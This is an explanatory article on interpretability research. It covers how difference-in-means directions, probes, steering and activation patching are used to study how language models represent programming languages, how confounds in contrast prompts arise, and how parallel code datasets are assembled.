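# Contrasting prompts across programming languages and other domains to study what language models represent

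## What a contrast between prompts can show about a model

A language model that writes software handles many programming languages with a single set of learned weights. Researchers study how the model represents each language by running it on prompts in that language and on comparable prompts in another, or in plain English, and recording the intermediate numbers it computes. They treat the difference between the two recordings as the model's representation of the language. This approach is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, and it requires little more than a model with open weights and two lists of prompts. The main difficulty is working out which difference between the prompts produced the difference in the recordings.

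Take a function that doubles a whole number, first in Python and then in Rust:

```python
def double(x):
    return 2 * x
```

```rust
fn double(x: i64) -> i64 {
    2 * x
}
```

A programmer would see these two functions as nearly the same computation, although Python's integers grow without limit and a 64-bit Rust integer can overflow. The text differs more. Rust uses `fn` where Python uses `def`, states the types, and needs braces, and this Rust version is longer and omits the word `return`. A competent model's internal state must reflect at least some of these differences, because closing the Python function with a brace would be a syntax error.

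### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then computes a probability for every token that might come next. Inside the model, each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, and several thousand in most current models.

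That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write, leaving out a rescaling step, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

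The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_\ell$. In the doubling function, the vector for `fn` enters the sum before the first layer and stays in it unless a later layer adds a term that cancels it. The hidden state on the `*` can differ between the two versions, although the token is the same, because the attention modules can draw on the earlier tokens `fn` and `i64` in one version and `def` in the other.

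A forty-token prompt produces 1,200 hidden states in a thirty-layer model, so every study has to choose which ones to compare. Many use the last token of the prompt. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) averages over the last few tokens. The choice affects what the contrast measures. The Python function above ends in an `x` and the Rust function in a closing brace, so a comparison at the last token also includes the difference between those two tokens.

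Researchers can also look inside the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons, and each has one activation value per token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that individual neurons are more likely to be interpretable because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. Many neurons still respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

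No single number in a hidden state of the residual stream has special standing, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across all the numbers, and hidden states differ in how far they lie along it. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find good support for this with some concepts, but also solid counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all of them, so a study of programming languages has to test it.

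### Subtracting one mean from another

The usual way to get a direction is the difference in means. Let $P$ be a set of prompts in the language of interest and $N$ the prompts on the reference side, meaning whatever the language is up against. At layer $\ell$ the language direction is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x).$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and suppose a model gave these (invented) values for three tasks, each written in both languages:

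| Task | Python | Rust | Rust minus Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number | (1, 2) | (5, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Reverse a string | (3, 6) | (6, 8) | (3, 2) |
| Largest item of a list | (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Mean | (3, 3) | (7, 4) | (4, 1) |

With Python as the reference, the Rust direction is (7, 4) − (3, 3) = (4, 1). When every prompt has a partner, averaging the pair differences gives the same result as subtracting the two means. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) prefer to average the pair differences because they can then inspect the quality of individual pairs.

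The task matters a great deal in these numbers. Within Python alone, doubling and reversing lie (2, 4) apart, which is a bigger gap than the one between the languages. It leaves no trace in the direction because each task occurs once on each side. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, put the reasoning into an equation. They model the internal state for a coding task as approximately

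$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(\text{function}) + Z_L(\text{language}) + Z_S(\text{strategy}),$$

where $Z_0$ is common to all tasks and the strategy is, say, recursion or a loop. (Their $Z$ is the store of values that later tokens attend to, not the hidden state as such, but the arithmetic carries over.) Subtract two states that share function and strategy, and only the two language parts remain. Christensen and colleagues also run the subtraction the other way, with two functions in one language, so that the language part drops out. The sum is an approximation. In the table the reversal pair misses the mean difference by (−1, 1) and the list pair by (1, −1), and averaging takes care of that as well, as long as such misses have no common tendency.

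The contrast isolates the programming language only if both sides have the same mix of tasks. If the Rust side held three string-reversal prompts, all at (6, 8), and the Python side kept its mixture, the result would be (6, 8) − (3, 3) = (3, 5). This is the sum of the earlier difference, (4, 1), and the step from the average Rust prompt to the string-reversal one, (−1, 4). The second part is related to strings rather than Rust, and it is as long as the first.

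### From one pair to hundreds

Researchers used this kind of subtraction before large language models existed. Some found directions in image generators that add a smile to a face, and others did arithmetic on word vectors to solve analogies. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to text generation with a single contrast pair, two prompts meant to differ in one property. They subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", added the result to the hidden states of an unrelated prompt, and got warmer text. When they added a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without the vector.

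So one pair can be enough to change a model's output, but it is a poor basis for a claim about a language. Each of the three pairs in the table, taken alone, gives a different "Rust direction". In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, also cited as Rimsky et al., 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues objected that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours and was sensitive to the choice of prompts. They averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and ended in different answer letters, so they differed in a single token. The researchers expected this to isolate the behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables".

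Subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's cancels whatever the two prompts of a pair share, but it keeps any difference that recurs from pair to pair, however many pairs are used. Suppose that in the invented model, being in Rust moves only the first number, by 4, and the 1 in the second place comes from Rust prompts being longer. The six hidden states in the table would be the same, and three thousand pairs would still give (4, 1), only more precisely. Length is then a confound, a property other than the language that differs systematically between the two sides, and subtraction cannot separate its effect from that of the language.

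Even a contrast between prompts that differ by one token can be confounded. Panickssery and colleagues found that the hidden states always separated by answer letter, whatever the behaviour. If the answer showing the target behaviour had always been labelled "A", their direction would also have captured the difference between letters.

When the two prompts in a pair are less closely matched, the contrast picks up more unintended differences. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a "formality" pair that contrasts a professional email about quarterly results with a text message to a friend, so the medium and the recipient change along with the tone. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for image generation built from prompts for, say, a young woman and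 an old man, and moving along it also changed the person's sex. Wang and colleagues list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task among the things that commonly differ between the two sides. Python and Rust versions of the same function differ in at least the first three.

Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that adding the mean difference to the hidden states on one side of a contrast brings them closer to their partners on the other, in average squared distance, than adding any other constant vector. If every pair differed by the same vector, the mean difference would be that vector. But the theorem holds whatever caused the difference between the two sides, so if some of it comes from prompt length, the mean difference includes that part too.

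### Readable, used, and in one place

After finding a direction, researchers may write that the model "represents Rust" at some layer. This can mean that an observer can tell the language from the hidden state, that the model uses this information to choose its next token, or that the information is found only in this part of the model. These are separate claims, and authors easily confuse them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half admit a stronger reading than the method behind them supports. They counted verbs like "encodes" as causal and concede that some of the mismatch may just reflect the field's conventions, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

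Testing whether the language can be read from the hidden states requires predicting it on new prompts. In the invented example, multiplying each hidden state by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives scores of 6, 18 and 21 for the Python prompts and 23, 32 and 41 for the Rust prompts, so a cutoff at 22 sorts all six. That proves little, since the same six prompts produced both the direction and the cutoff. A proper test is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the language from hidden states, and score it on prompts that were not used in training. Barez and colleagues recommend also training a second probe on random labels, to see how much of the accuracy comes from the classifier's own flexibility. A probe for the language a model is reading is almost certain to succeed anyway, because a text search for `fn` would sort most of the prompts and the vector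 for `fn` is in the residual stream from the start.

To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and watch the output. Steering does this by adding the direction to the hidden states during generation. Adding (4, 1) to Python doubling at (1, 2) gives (5, 3), the position of Rust doubling. If the model then writes Rust, the direction causally influences its output. Rahman and colleagues report shifts of this kind for Python against C++. Joshi and colleagues would call the direction only a control handle, because it may combine several properties. In the example, steering adds the length part along with the language part, so a researcher can't tell from a switch to Rust which part caused it.

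One can also take the information away. Amnesic probing removes from each hidden state its component along a probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Projecting out $w$ = (4, 1) moves both doubling prompts to the same point, about (−0.41, 1.65). The reversal prompts end up at (−1.24, 4.94) for Python and (−1.53, 6.12) for Rust, so some information about the language survives the projection. If the model then writes worse code, it was relying on something that the projection removed. If its output doesn't change, the result is less informative, because the model may also hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching avoids erasure by copying an activation from the run on the Rust prompt into the run on the Python prompt. The researcher then checks whether the output shifts toward Rust.

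A probe's success at reading a property from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses that property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts early work with amnesic probing, which found that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the property matters to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the image tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In middle layers, patching them changed the answer, though probes could read little from them. Neither result involves code, but nothing about the mismatch looks specific to images.

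The claim that the information is in one place is the hardest to support, because it is partly a claim about all the other places. Supporting it requires making the same intervention in each part of the model and finding an effect in only one. Probes can't replace these interventions, because they measure whether information can be read from a part of the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a full probe succeeded at every layer. A probe limited to the single direction under study succeeded only at layers 0 to 15, while intervening on that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. A sparse probe, which is limited to a few neurons, can suggest where to look, but it also measures readability.

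A strong effect in one part of the model does not rule out the other parts either. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching a component shows it is sufficient to change the output, but a different component might have been sufficient too. If a study ties Rust to twenty neurons, setting those neurons to zero should make the model worse at Rust but not at Python, and setting twenty others to zero should not have the same effect. Even if both results hold, they rule out only the alternatives that were tested.

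## Choosing what a programming language is compared with

The Rust direction in the doubling example was Rust minus Python. If the reference side were English descriptions of the same three tasks, the same Rust prompts would give a different vector, which would contrast Rust with English instead of Python. Researchers choose among four kinds of reference side: English text, code in one other language, code in all the other languages together, and a neutral prompt, which requests code without naming or hinting at a language.

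| Reference side | What Rust minus the reference contains | Question it mostly answers |
|---|---|---|
| English text | What all code shares, plus what is particular to Rust | Is this code? |
| One other language, say Python | Rust's particulars minus Python's | Which of these two is the model reading? |
| All other languages together | Rust's particulars minus the average of the others' | Which language is the model reading? |
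| Neutral prompt | The mention of Rust, plus the plan to write Rust minus the default plan | Which language does the request name, and which will the model write? |

### English text or other code

Most of the features that distinguish a Rust prompt from an English one, such as brackets, operators and short invented names, also appear in Python prompts. English and code with the same meaning are also difficult to obtain, as Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*. Earlier work on Python had tested only a few targeted cases, such as the English word "and" against the Python comma.

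The choice of comparison can change a study's main finding. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) used competition solutions in eleven languages to study whether any programming language is central in three code models. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They found no single centre when they compared the languages with each other, but high-level scripting languages were closest when they compared the languages with English problem descriptions.

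They also found that the English comparison was more exposed to program length. Before they controlled for it, a language's similarity to English followed the average length of its programs with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.88 in CodeLlama. Between code languages the correlation never exceeded 0.49. (StarEncoder, the smallest of the three, showed little of this for English.)

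When the reference is other code, a researcher can compare a language with one other language or with all the others pooled. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, call these pairwise and one-sided contrasts. Nine languages give 36 pairwise directions and nine one-sided ones. A pairwise direction is an axis between two languages and isn't designed for a third. If Haskell code scores halfway between Python and C++, it aligns weakly with both, and a researcher learns little about Haskell from the score.

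Pooling has a convenient property. Let $m_i$ be the mean hidden state for language $i$, and $\bar m$ the average of these means over $K$ languages. Then

$$m_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} m_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(m_i - \bar m),$$

so subtracting the other languages gives the same direction as subtracting the average of all of them. Diera and colleagues subtract the mean of the whole pool, and they have a strong reason to. In their models, even randomly paired code samples had an average cosine of at least 0.74 at every layer, because the hidden states have a large component in common. Subtracting the mean removes that component.

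The result depends on which languages are in the pool, though. A direction found by contrasting Rust with C, C++, C# and Java largely points away from the C family, and adding Haskell and Lisp to the pool would change it. The score that Kargaran and colleagues use to find language-specific neurons compares each language with ten others and with English, so English is one-twelfth of that comparison.

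### Neutral prompts and translation prompts

A neutral prompt may be a poor reference for Python in a study of what a model is about to write, because the model may write Python anyway. Rahman and colleagues made neutral versions of 162 coding problems by deleting the function signature and keeping the problem statement. They used these prompts to test their steering and kept C++ as the reference for Python. Without steering, all three models defaulted to Python on the neutral prompts and rarely wrote C++.

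A neutral prompt therefore works much like a request for Python. If a model already plans to write Python, subtracting a neutral prompt from one that asks for Python leaves little more than the effect of the word "Python". The same subtraction for Rust leaves the effect of the word "Rust" plus the change of plan from Python to Rust. A researcher who compared the two directions could conclude that the model represents Rust more strongly, when the difference came from the model's default to Python.

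Leaving the language out of the request and appending the answer instead doesn't help either. Drechsel and Herbold point out that two prompts with the same beginning have the same hidden states up to the first token that differs. If the same neutral request is followed by Rust code in one prompt and Python code in the other, subtracting the hidden states just before the code starts gives exactly zero, and one token later the input already includes some of the code.

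Translation prompts better separate a model's input language from its output language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used them for natural languages in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each prompt contained five words with their translations and a sixth without one, so the researchers could vary the input language, the output language and the word independently. Kargaran and colleagues adapted the format to code. Their prompts contain four snippets with translations and a fifth to translate, and cover 42 input-output pairs drawn from seven programming languages.

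To isolate Rust as an output language, one can compare it with Go while both take the same inputs:

$$\tfrac12\big[h(\text{Python}\to\text{Rust}) + h(\text{Java}\to\text{Rust})\big] - \tfrac12\big[h(\text{Python}\to\text{Go}) + h(\text{Java}\to\text{Go})\big].$$

Each side has Python as input once and Java as input once, so the effects of the input language cancel to the extent that input and output effects are additive. Grouping the same four prompts by input instead contrasts Python and Java as languages being read.

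The separation is incomplete because these prompts put a label such as "Rust:" right before the answer, naming the language the model will write. Replacing the labels with arbitrary letters would remove the name, but the model would still have read Rust code in the worked examples. A useful check is to compare Python-to-Rust prompts with Rust-to-Python ones. Both contain the same two languages in swapped roles, so a direction for Rust as output should still distinguish them.

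Dumas and colleagues found that the output language and the concept can be separated inside Llama 2 7B, at least for single words. In their illustration, one prompt translates "book" from German to Italian and another translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. With patches up to layer 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for lemon. Patches at layers 12 to 16 produced the Italian word for lemon, and later patches produced the Italian word for book. The last token therefore encodes the output language before the concept, and for a few layers a patch can change the language without changing the concept.

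For whole sentences, *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that separate small sets of attention heads handle the target language and the sentence's meaning. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the word-translation format to study how shared concepts emerge during training. For code, Kargaran and colleagues report that intermediate layers favour the output language's keywords over the input language's, but they did not swap activations between runs.

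### What a shared English side does to the directions

Many studies still use English as the reference side, because it is easy to write English prompts and they work for any number of languages. The cost appears when a researcher compares the resulting directions with each other. Suppose every code language differs from English by a shared component $s$ of length 3, plus a component $u_i$ of its own of length 1, with all of these perpendicular. The direction for language $i$ is $v_i = s + u_i$, and for two languages

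$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{s\cdot s}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.9.$$

The two directions look nearly identical even though their language-specific parts are unrelated. So a cosine of 0.9 between "the Rust direction" and "the Haskell direction" is not evidence that the model treats Rust and Haskell alike.

Part of $s$ can come from the English prompts rather than from what all code has in common. In the extreme case where the mean states for Rust, Haskell and English are perpendicular and equally long, the two code languages share nothing. Subtracting the English mean from both still gives directions with a cosine of 0.5, because both then contain the negative of the English mean. A French direction built by subtracting the English mean would contain it too.

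If both directions use the same English prompts, with mean $e$, the problem has a simple fix:

$$v_{\text{Rust}} - v_{\text{Python}} = (m_{\text{Rust}} - e) - (m_{\text{Python}} - e) = m_{\text{Rust}} - m_{\text{Python}}.$$

Subtracting the Python direction from the Rust direction cancels whatever the two languages share. It also cancels English exactly if both directions use the same English prompts, even badly chosen ones. In the invented example, the result is $u_{\text{Rust}} - u_{\text{Python}}$, with length $\sqrt 2$. If the directions use different English prompts, the difference between the two English means remains. With 30 independently drawn prompts in each set, that difference is typically about a quarter as long as the distance of a single English prompt from the English average. This could matter because the language-specific parts may be short too.

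With more than two languages, one can subtract the average direction from each. This subtraction alone makes the cosines between the new directions slightly negative. For nine languages with perpendicular components of equal length, the cosine is −1/8, so a small negative value doesn't mean that two languages are opposites. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's yes-or-no answers affect its later ones, instead estimates a shared direction from questions in other domains only, then splits each question's direction into a component along the shared one and a remainder. With nine code languages, this would mean estimating the shared part for Rust from the other eight, so that Rust has no influence on the estimate of what it supposedly shares. In the invented example, about 0.04 of the shared length of 3 is left in the remainder.

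### Nine programming languages among thirty-three directions

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built programming-language directions by contrasting code with English, and tested them together with directions from other domains. Nine of their 33 directions are for C++, Go, Haskell, Java, JavaScript, Lisp, Python, Rust and TypeScript, each built from 30 pairs of an English prompt and an equivalent code snippet. Ten are for natural languages, built from 36 English prompts and their translations. The other fourteen are for semantic contrasts such as gender, tense, wealth and sentiment, mostly built from 30 pairs each.

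Their question was about features in general. Many researchers believe that a model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, which they call superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the others. Theoretical work predicts that a model computing with features in superposition must suppress small disturbances, but less along true feature directions than along other directions. This would remove the noise while keeping the features usable.

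To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the last token of a five-token web text and rotated its hidden state at layer 2 toward a chosen direction, without changing its length. They then ran the remaining layers and measured the response, which is how far the hidden state at the second-to-last layer had moved. Small rotations barely change it, and researchers call this flat stretch an activation plateau. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which the response crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses, and they took medians over 30 texts.

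The main measurement concerns mixtures. They made the two directions of a pair perpendicular and rotated the hidden state toward a blend, where the mixing angle $\varphi$ runs from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second). Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions and $\alpha_\varphi$ the one for the blend. The push at which the blend breaks the plateau has a part along each direction, and dividing each part by the push that this direction needs alone gives

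$$x = \cos\varphi\,\frac{\sin\alpha_\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}, \qquad y = \sin\varphi\,\frac{\sin\alpha_\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}.$$

They then fit the exponent $p$ in $x^p + y^p = 1$.

At $p=2$ a blend breaks the plateau as easily as the pure directions, once each is on its own scale. Above 2, a blend needs a larger push, which means that the model is specially sensitive to the pure directions. For two equally sensitive directions and an even blend, the sine of the angle must grow by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$. This is the result on Gemma-2-9B:

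| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs, all three families | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from hidden states, and MELBO searches for directions that change later layers most. Principal components are the directions along which hidden states vary most. The first three rows are candidates for features and the last three are controls. The difference is consistent but modest. At 2.42, an even blend has to go about 6% further than a pure direction, and the maximum under the formula is 41%.

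When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated pairs of contrast directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrast-pair result held across all variations in layer, response measure, threshold, type of input text and model (six models in total), with a mean exponent between 2.24 and 2.63. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, the exponents were 3 to 3.4, and moderately misaligning the directions lowered them to between 2.3 and 2.6. Imperfect directions may therefore explain the lower values in real models.

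They also offer other readings. For example, the model may push hidden states back toward the region where they normally lie, without treating particular directions as features. In preliminary work, a search for directions with a high exponent found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Serious candidates can also fail the test. Ferreira da Silva later reported that J-lens directions, a type of direction proposed by Anthropic, failed it in Qwen3.6-27B.

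Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't report whether programming-language directions behaved differently from semantic or natural-language ones. They pool the exponents of all contrast pairs, and the average of 2.42 is compatible with one family sitting near 2. There is some reason to check programming languages separately, because the default setting takes the last token at layer 2, where only two layers have added context. If English prompts and code snippets end in different tokens, as the two doubling functions did, that difference alone could make up a good part of a "Rust" direction. Deeper layers also gave exponents above 2, but those results are pooled too.

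### The pairs that the overlap filter removed

Thirty-three directions form 528 pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim dropped every pair whose cosine was 0.1 or more in absolute value, which left 318 for the contrast-pair result. This was reasonable because their method needs perpendicular directions, and if two directions overlap a lot, making them perpendicular changes one of them substantially. At a cosine of 0.1, the adjusted direction is still more than 99% aligned with the original.

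If the Rust and Python directions have a cosine of 0.9, as in the invented example, making the Rust direction perpendicular to the Python direction removes nearly all of what they share. The result has a cosine of only 0.44 with the original Rust direction, but 0.97 with plain Rust minus Python. The experiment would then mix "Python rather than English" with "Rust rather than Python", which is an interesting pair but doesn't match the labels.

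The filter therefore tends to remove the pairs that would show whether a model distinguishes one programming language from another. In the shared-component model, a pair of programming languages passes only if the shared part is less than a third as long as each language's own part. That seems unlikely when the reference is English, unless the languages' own parts happen to point in opposing directions. There are only 36 pairs of programming languages, and the pooled result may include few or none of them.

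The filter dropped 210 pairs of directions, at least 39 of which involve a semantic direction. The language directions form only 171 pairs, with 45 among the ten natural languages, 36 among the nine programming languages, and 90 that combine the two. A figure caption in the paper places most of the dropped pairs inside the natural-language block. This can't be right if the block contains only pairs of two natural languages, since at least 165 of the dropped pairs must lie outside it. Perhaps the caption refers to every pair with at least one natural language, of which there are 275.

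Some overlap across families is expected because two families subtract English. But a tense or gender direction has English on both sides, so subtracting English doesn't explain its overlap with other directions. Other regularities in the prompts might, such as their length or how they end. In the controls, which are differences between randomly chosen texts, the same filter dropped 70 of 780 pairs (9%), compared with 40% of the contrast pairs.

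It also matters whether the nine programming languages share one set of English prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim state that the ten natural languages do. They describe 30 matched prompts per direction for the programming languages, but don't specify whether the English halves are the same. If they are, subtracting one language's raw mean difference from another's cancels the English parts and leaves a clean contrast between the two programming languages. The study rescales its directions to length 1, and the English parts of the rescaled directions cancel only if the original lengths were equal. The prompts are public, so a researcher who wants to reuse the directions can check whether the English halves match.

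### Directions from other domains as controls

Directions from other domains can show whether an effect is specific to programming languages or whether any direction of similar size would cause it. If a researcher adds a Rust-minus-English direction to a model's hidden states and the model's Python code stops working, the usual control is a random direction of the same length, which is a weak control. Heimersheim and Mendel reported in *Interim research report* (2024) that pushing a hidden state toward another real one changed a model's output more than pushing it in a random direction. In a later edit, one of them wrote that baseline effects may largely explain the difference.

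The random-difference directions in the 2026 study are a stricter control. Each is the average of 30 differences between hidden states of randomly paired texts, so it statistically resembles real hidden states but has no common concept. These directions have an exponent of 2.05, so averaging differences between real texts is probably not enough to produce the higher exponent for contrast pairs.

Directions for other concepts are stronger controls because they also come from coherent contrasts. If a past-tense direction breaks the Python code as often as the Rust direction does, the damage is what any strong push along a meaningful direction would do. If the tense direction leaves the code intact but French minus English breaks it, the cause is probably the move away from English. If Haskell minus English also breaks it but French minus English doesn't, the effect comes from code in general.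 A claim about Rust needs an effect that none of the Haskell, French and tense directions produces. The 33 directions would allow this comparison for the exponent, but pooling them treats the semantic and natural-language directions as more examples of the same phenomenon instead of as controls.

The comparison is only fair if the directions have the same length. In the invented example, Rust minus English has length $\sqrt{10}$ and Rust minus Python has length $\sqrt 2$, so adding each with a coefficient of 1 moves the model's activations more than twice as far in the first case. Rescaling all directions to the same length fixes this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did so and still found that sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions on one of their measures. With that much variation, a single control direction at a single strength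 can make almost any language direction look special or ordinary. Testing several controls, each over a range of strengths, gives a much better idea of how unusual the language direction is.

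## Building prompt sets that match in everything but the language

If the Rust programs in a study solve harder problems than the Python ones, or have longer comments, that difference ends up in the Rust direction. To avoid this, a researcher has to find tasks that exist in every language, obtain matching programs for them, and match the text around the code. The researcher also has to check that the versions do the same thing and hold back some problems for testing.

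### Choosing the tasks

A usable task makes equal sense in every language under study. To test which languages models prefer, *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) used benchmarks with plain-English task descriptions and excluded every task that refers to a programming language. Every language must also have the data types that the task uses. For *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated the prompts of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, into 18 other languages. They dropped three problems because the prompts contained Python helper functions. Up to five more failed to translate into some typed languages, because Python's `Any` type has no counterpart in C++ or Rust.

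A problem missing from one language should be removed from all of them. If the Python side keeps the five `Any` problems and the Rust side lacks them, the Python mean shifts slightly toward functions that handle values of mixed type. Five problems in 161 won't do much harm, but some collections have far larger gaps. XLCoST, a standard source of parallel code (programs in several languages that solve the same problem), has 11,198 programs in C++ and only 574 in C. Computing a C direction from all the available programs would compare a small and possibly unrepresentative selection of tasks with the full range.

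Kargaran and colleagues avoided this by keeping only programs that were available in all seven of their languages and had the same number of snippets in each. This left 581 snippets per language. A snippet is the code between two comments, so one program may contribute several, and the number of different tasks is probably well below 581.

### Obtaining each task in several languages

Most parallel code comes from GeeksforGeeks, a tutorial website with exercises on data structures and algorithms. Its solutions to a problem follow one template across languages, down to the variable names, and mostly share their comments. For *XLCoST* (2022), Zhu, Jain and colleagues collected 57,661 of these programs, covering 11,265 problems in C++, Java, Python, C#, JavaScript, PHP and C. They split each program at its comments and matched the pieces across languages by comparing the comments. If the comments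 were less than 80% similar on average, or their number differed, two of the researchers checked the programs by hand. They discarded programs whose comment counts differed by three or more. They also removed the comments, so researchers who want them in their prompts have to put them back. For studies of single functions, *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation* (2023) extracted 9,889 sets of parallel functions from this collection.

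XLCoST doesn't include Rust or Go. For these languages, the usual starting point is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem has a function signature, a description, a solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the right output for a given input. In *CodeGeeX*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) rewrote all 164 problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go to create HumanEval-X, which has 820 solutions in five languages, including the original Python. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) use HumanEval-X to measure what a model can no longer write after they switch off some of its neurons. *OctoPack* (2023) provides HumanEvalPack, a human-written version in six languages, including Rust.

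MultiPL-E covers many more languages but contains no solutions outside Python. Its small compilers translate the signature, the tests, the types and some words of the description, and leave the function body for the model to write. It therefore suits studies of the language a model writes in, but a study of how a model processes Rust code, for example, needs programs from another source.

Large public archives are less useful for matching programs across languages than their size suggests. CodeNet has 13.9 million programs in 55 languages, but Zhu and colleagues find that solutions to the same problem differ too much in logic and structure to align well. Some software projects exist in two languages, such as the search library Lucene in Java and C#, but *Automated Snippet-Alignment Data Augmentation for Code Translation* (2025) reports that such projects are relatively scarce even on GitHub.

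The remaining option is to have a model translate the programs. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) reports that the best of fourteen models got 61% of its Python-to-Rust translations right and the second-best 30%. For all fourteen, the most common failure was code that didn't compile. A compiler catches those failures, but translations that compile and behave differently from the original are harder to catch. *AlphaTrans* (2024) found that bugs in translated Java projects came mainly from mismatches between library functions and differences in how the languages themselves behave.

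The table sets these sources beside raw GitHub files and fixed templates, which come up again below.

| Source | Size | Languages | What matches | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeeksforGeeks subset | 581 snippets per language | C++, Java, Python, C#, JavaScript, PHP, C | Task, structure, variable names, most comments | Only algorithm exercises |
| XLCoST | 57,661 programs | The same seven | The same | Few C programs, and many programs don't compile |
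| HumanEval-X | 820 solutions | Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go | Task and description | Naming style and some expected outputs differ |
| MultiPL-E (HumanEval part) | Up to 161 prompts per language | Python and 18 others | Task, signature, examples | No translated solutions, and some wording differs |
| Raw GitHub files | 50,000 files per language in Kargaran and colleagues' study | Eleven in that study | Nothing by design | Subject, length and comments all vary |
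| Fixed templates | As many as one writes | Any | Nearly everything except syntax | Few constructions |

### One pair, line by line

The doubling function is too short to show most of the decisions. Here is a slightly longer task, with the two versions kept as close as the languages allow:

```python
# Return how many numbers are above the limit.
def count_above(numbers: list[int], limit: int) -> int:
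    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

```rust
// Return how many numbers are above the limit.
fn count_above(numbers: &[i64], limit: i64) -> i64 {
    let mut count = 0;
    for &n in numbers {
        if n > limit {
            count += 1;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

The name, the comment, the variable names and the method are the same. These differences remain:

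| Part | Python | Rust | Can the two match? |
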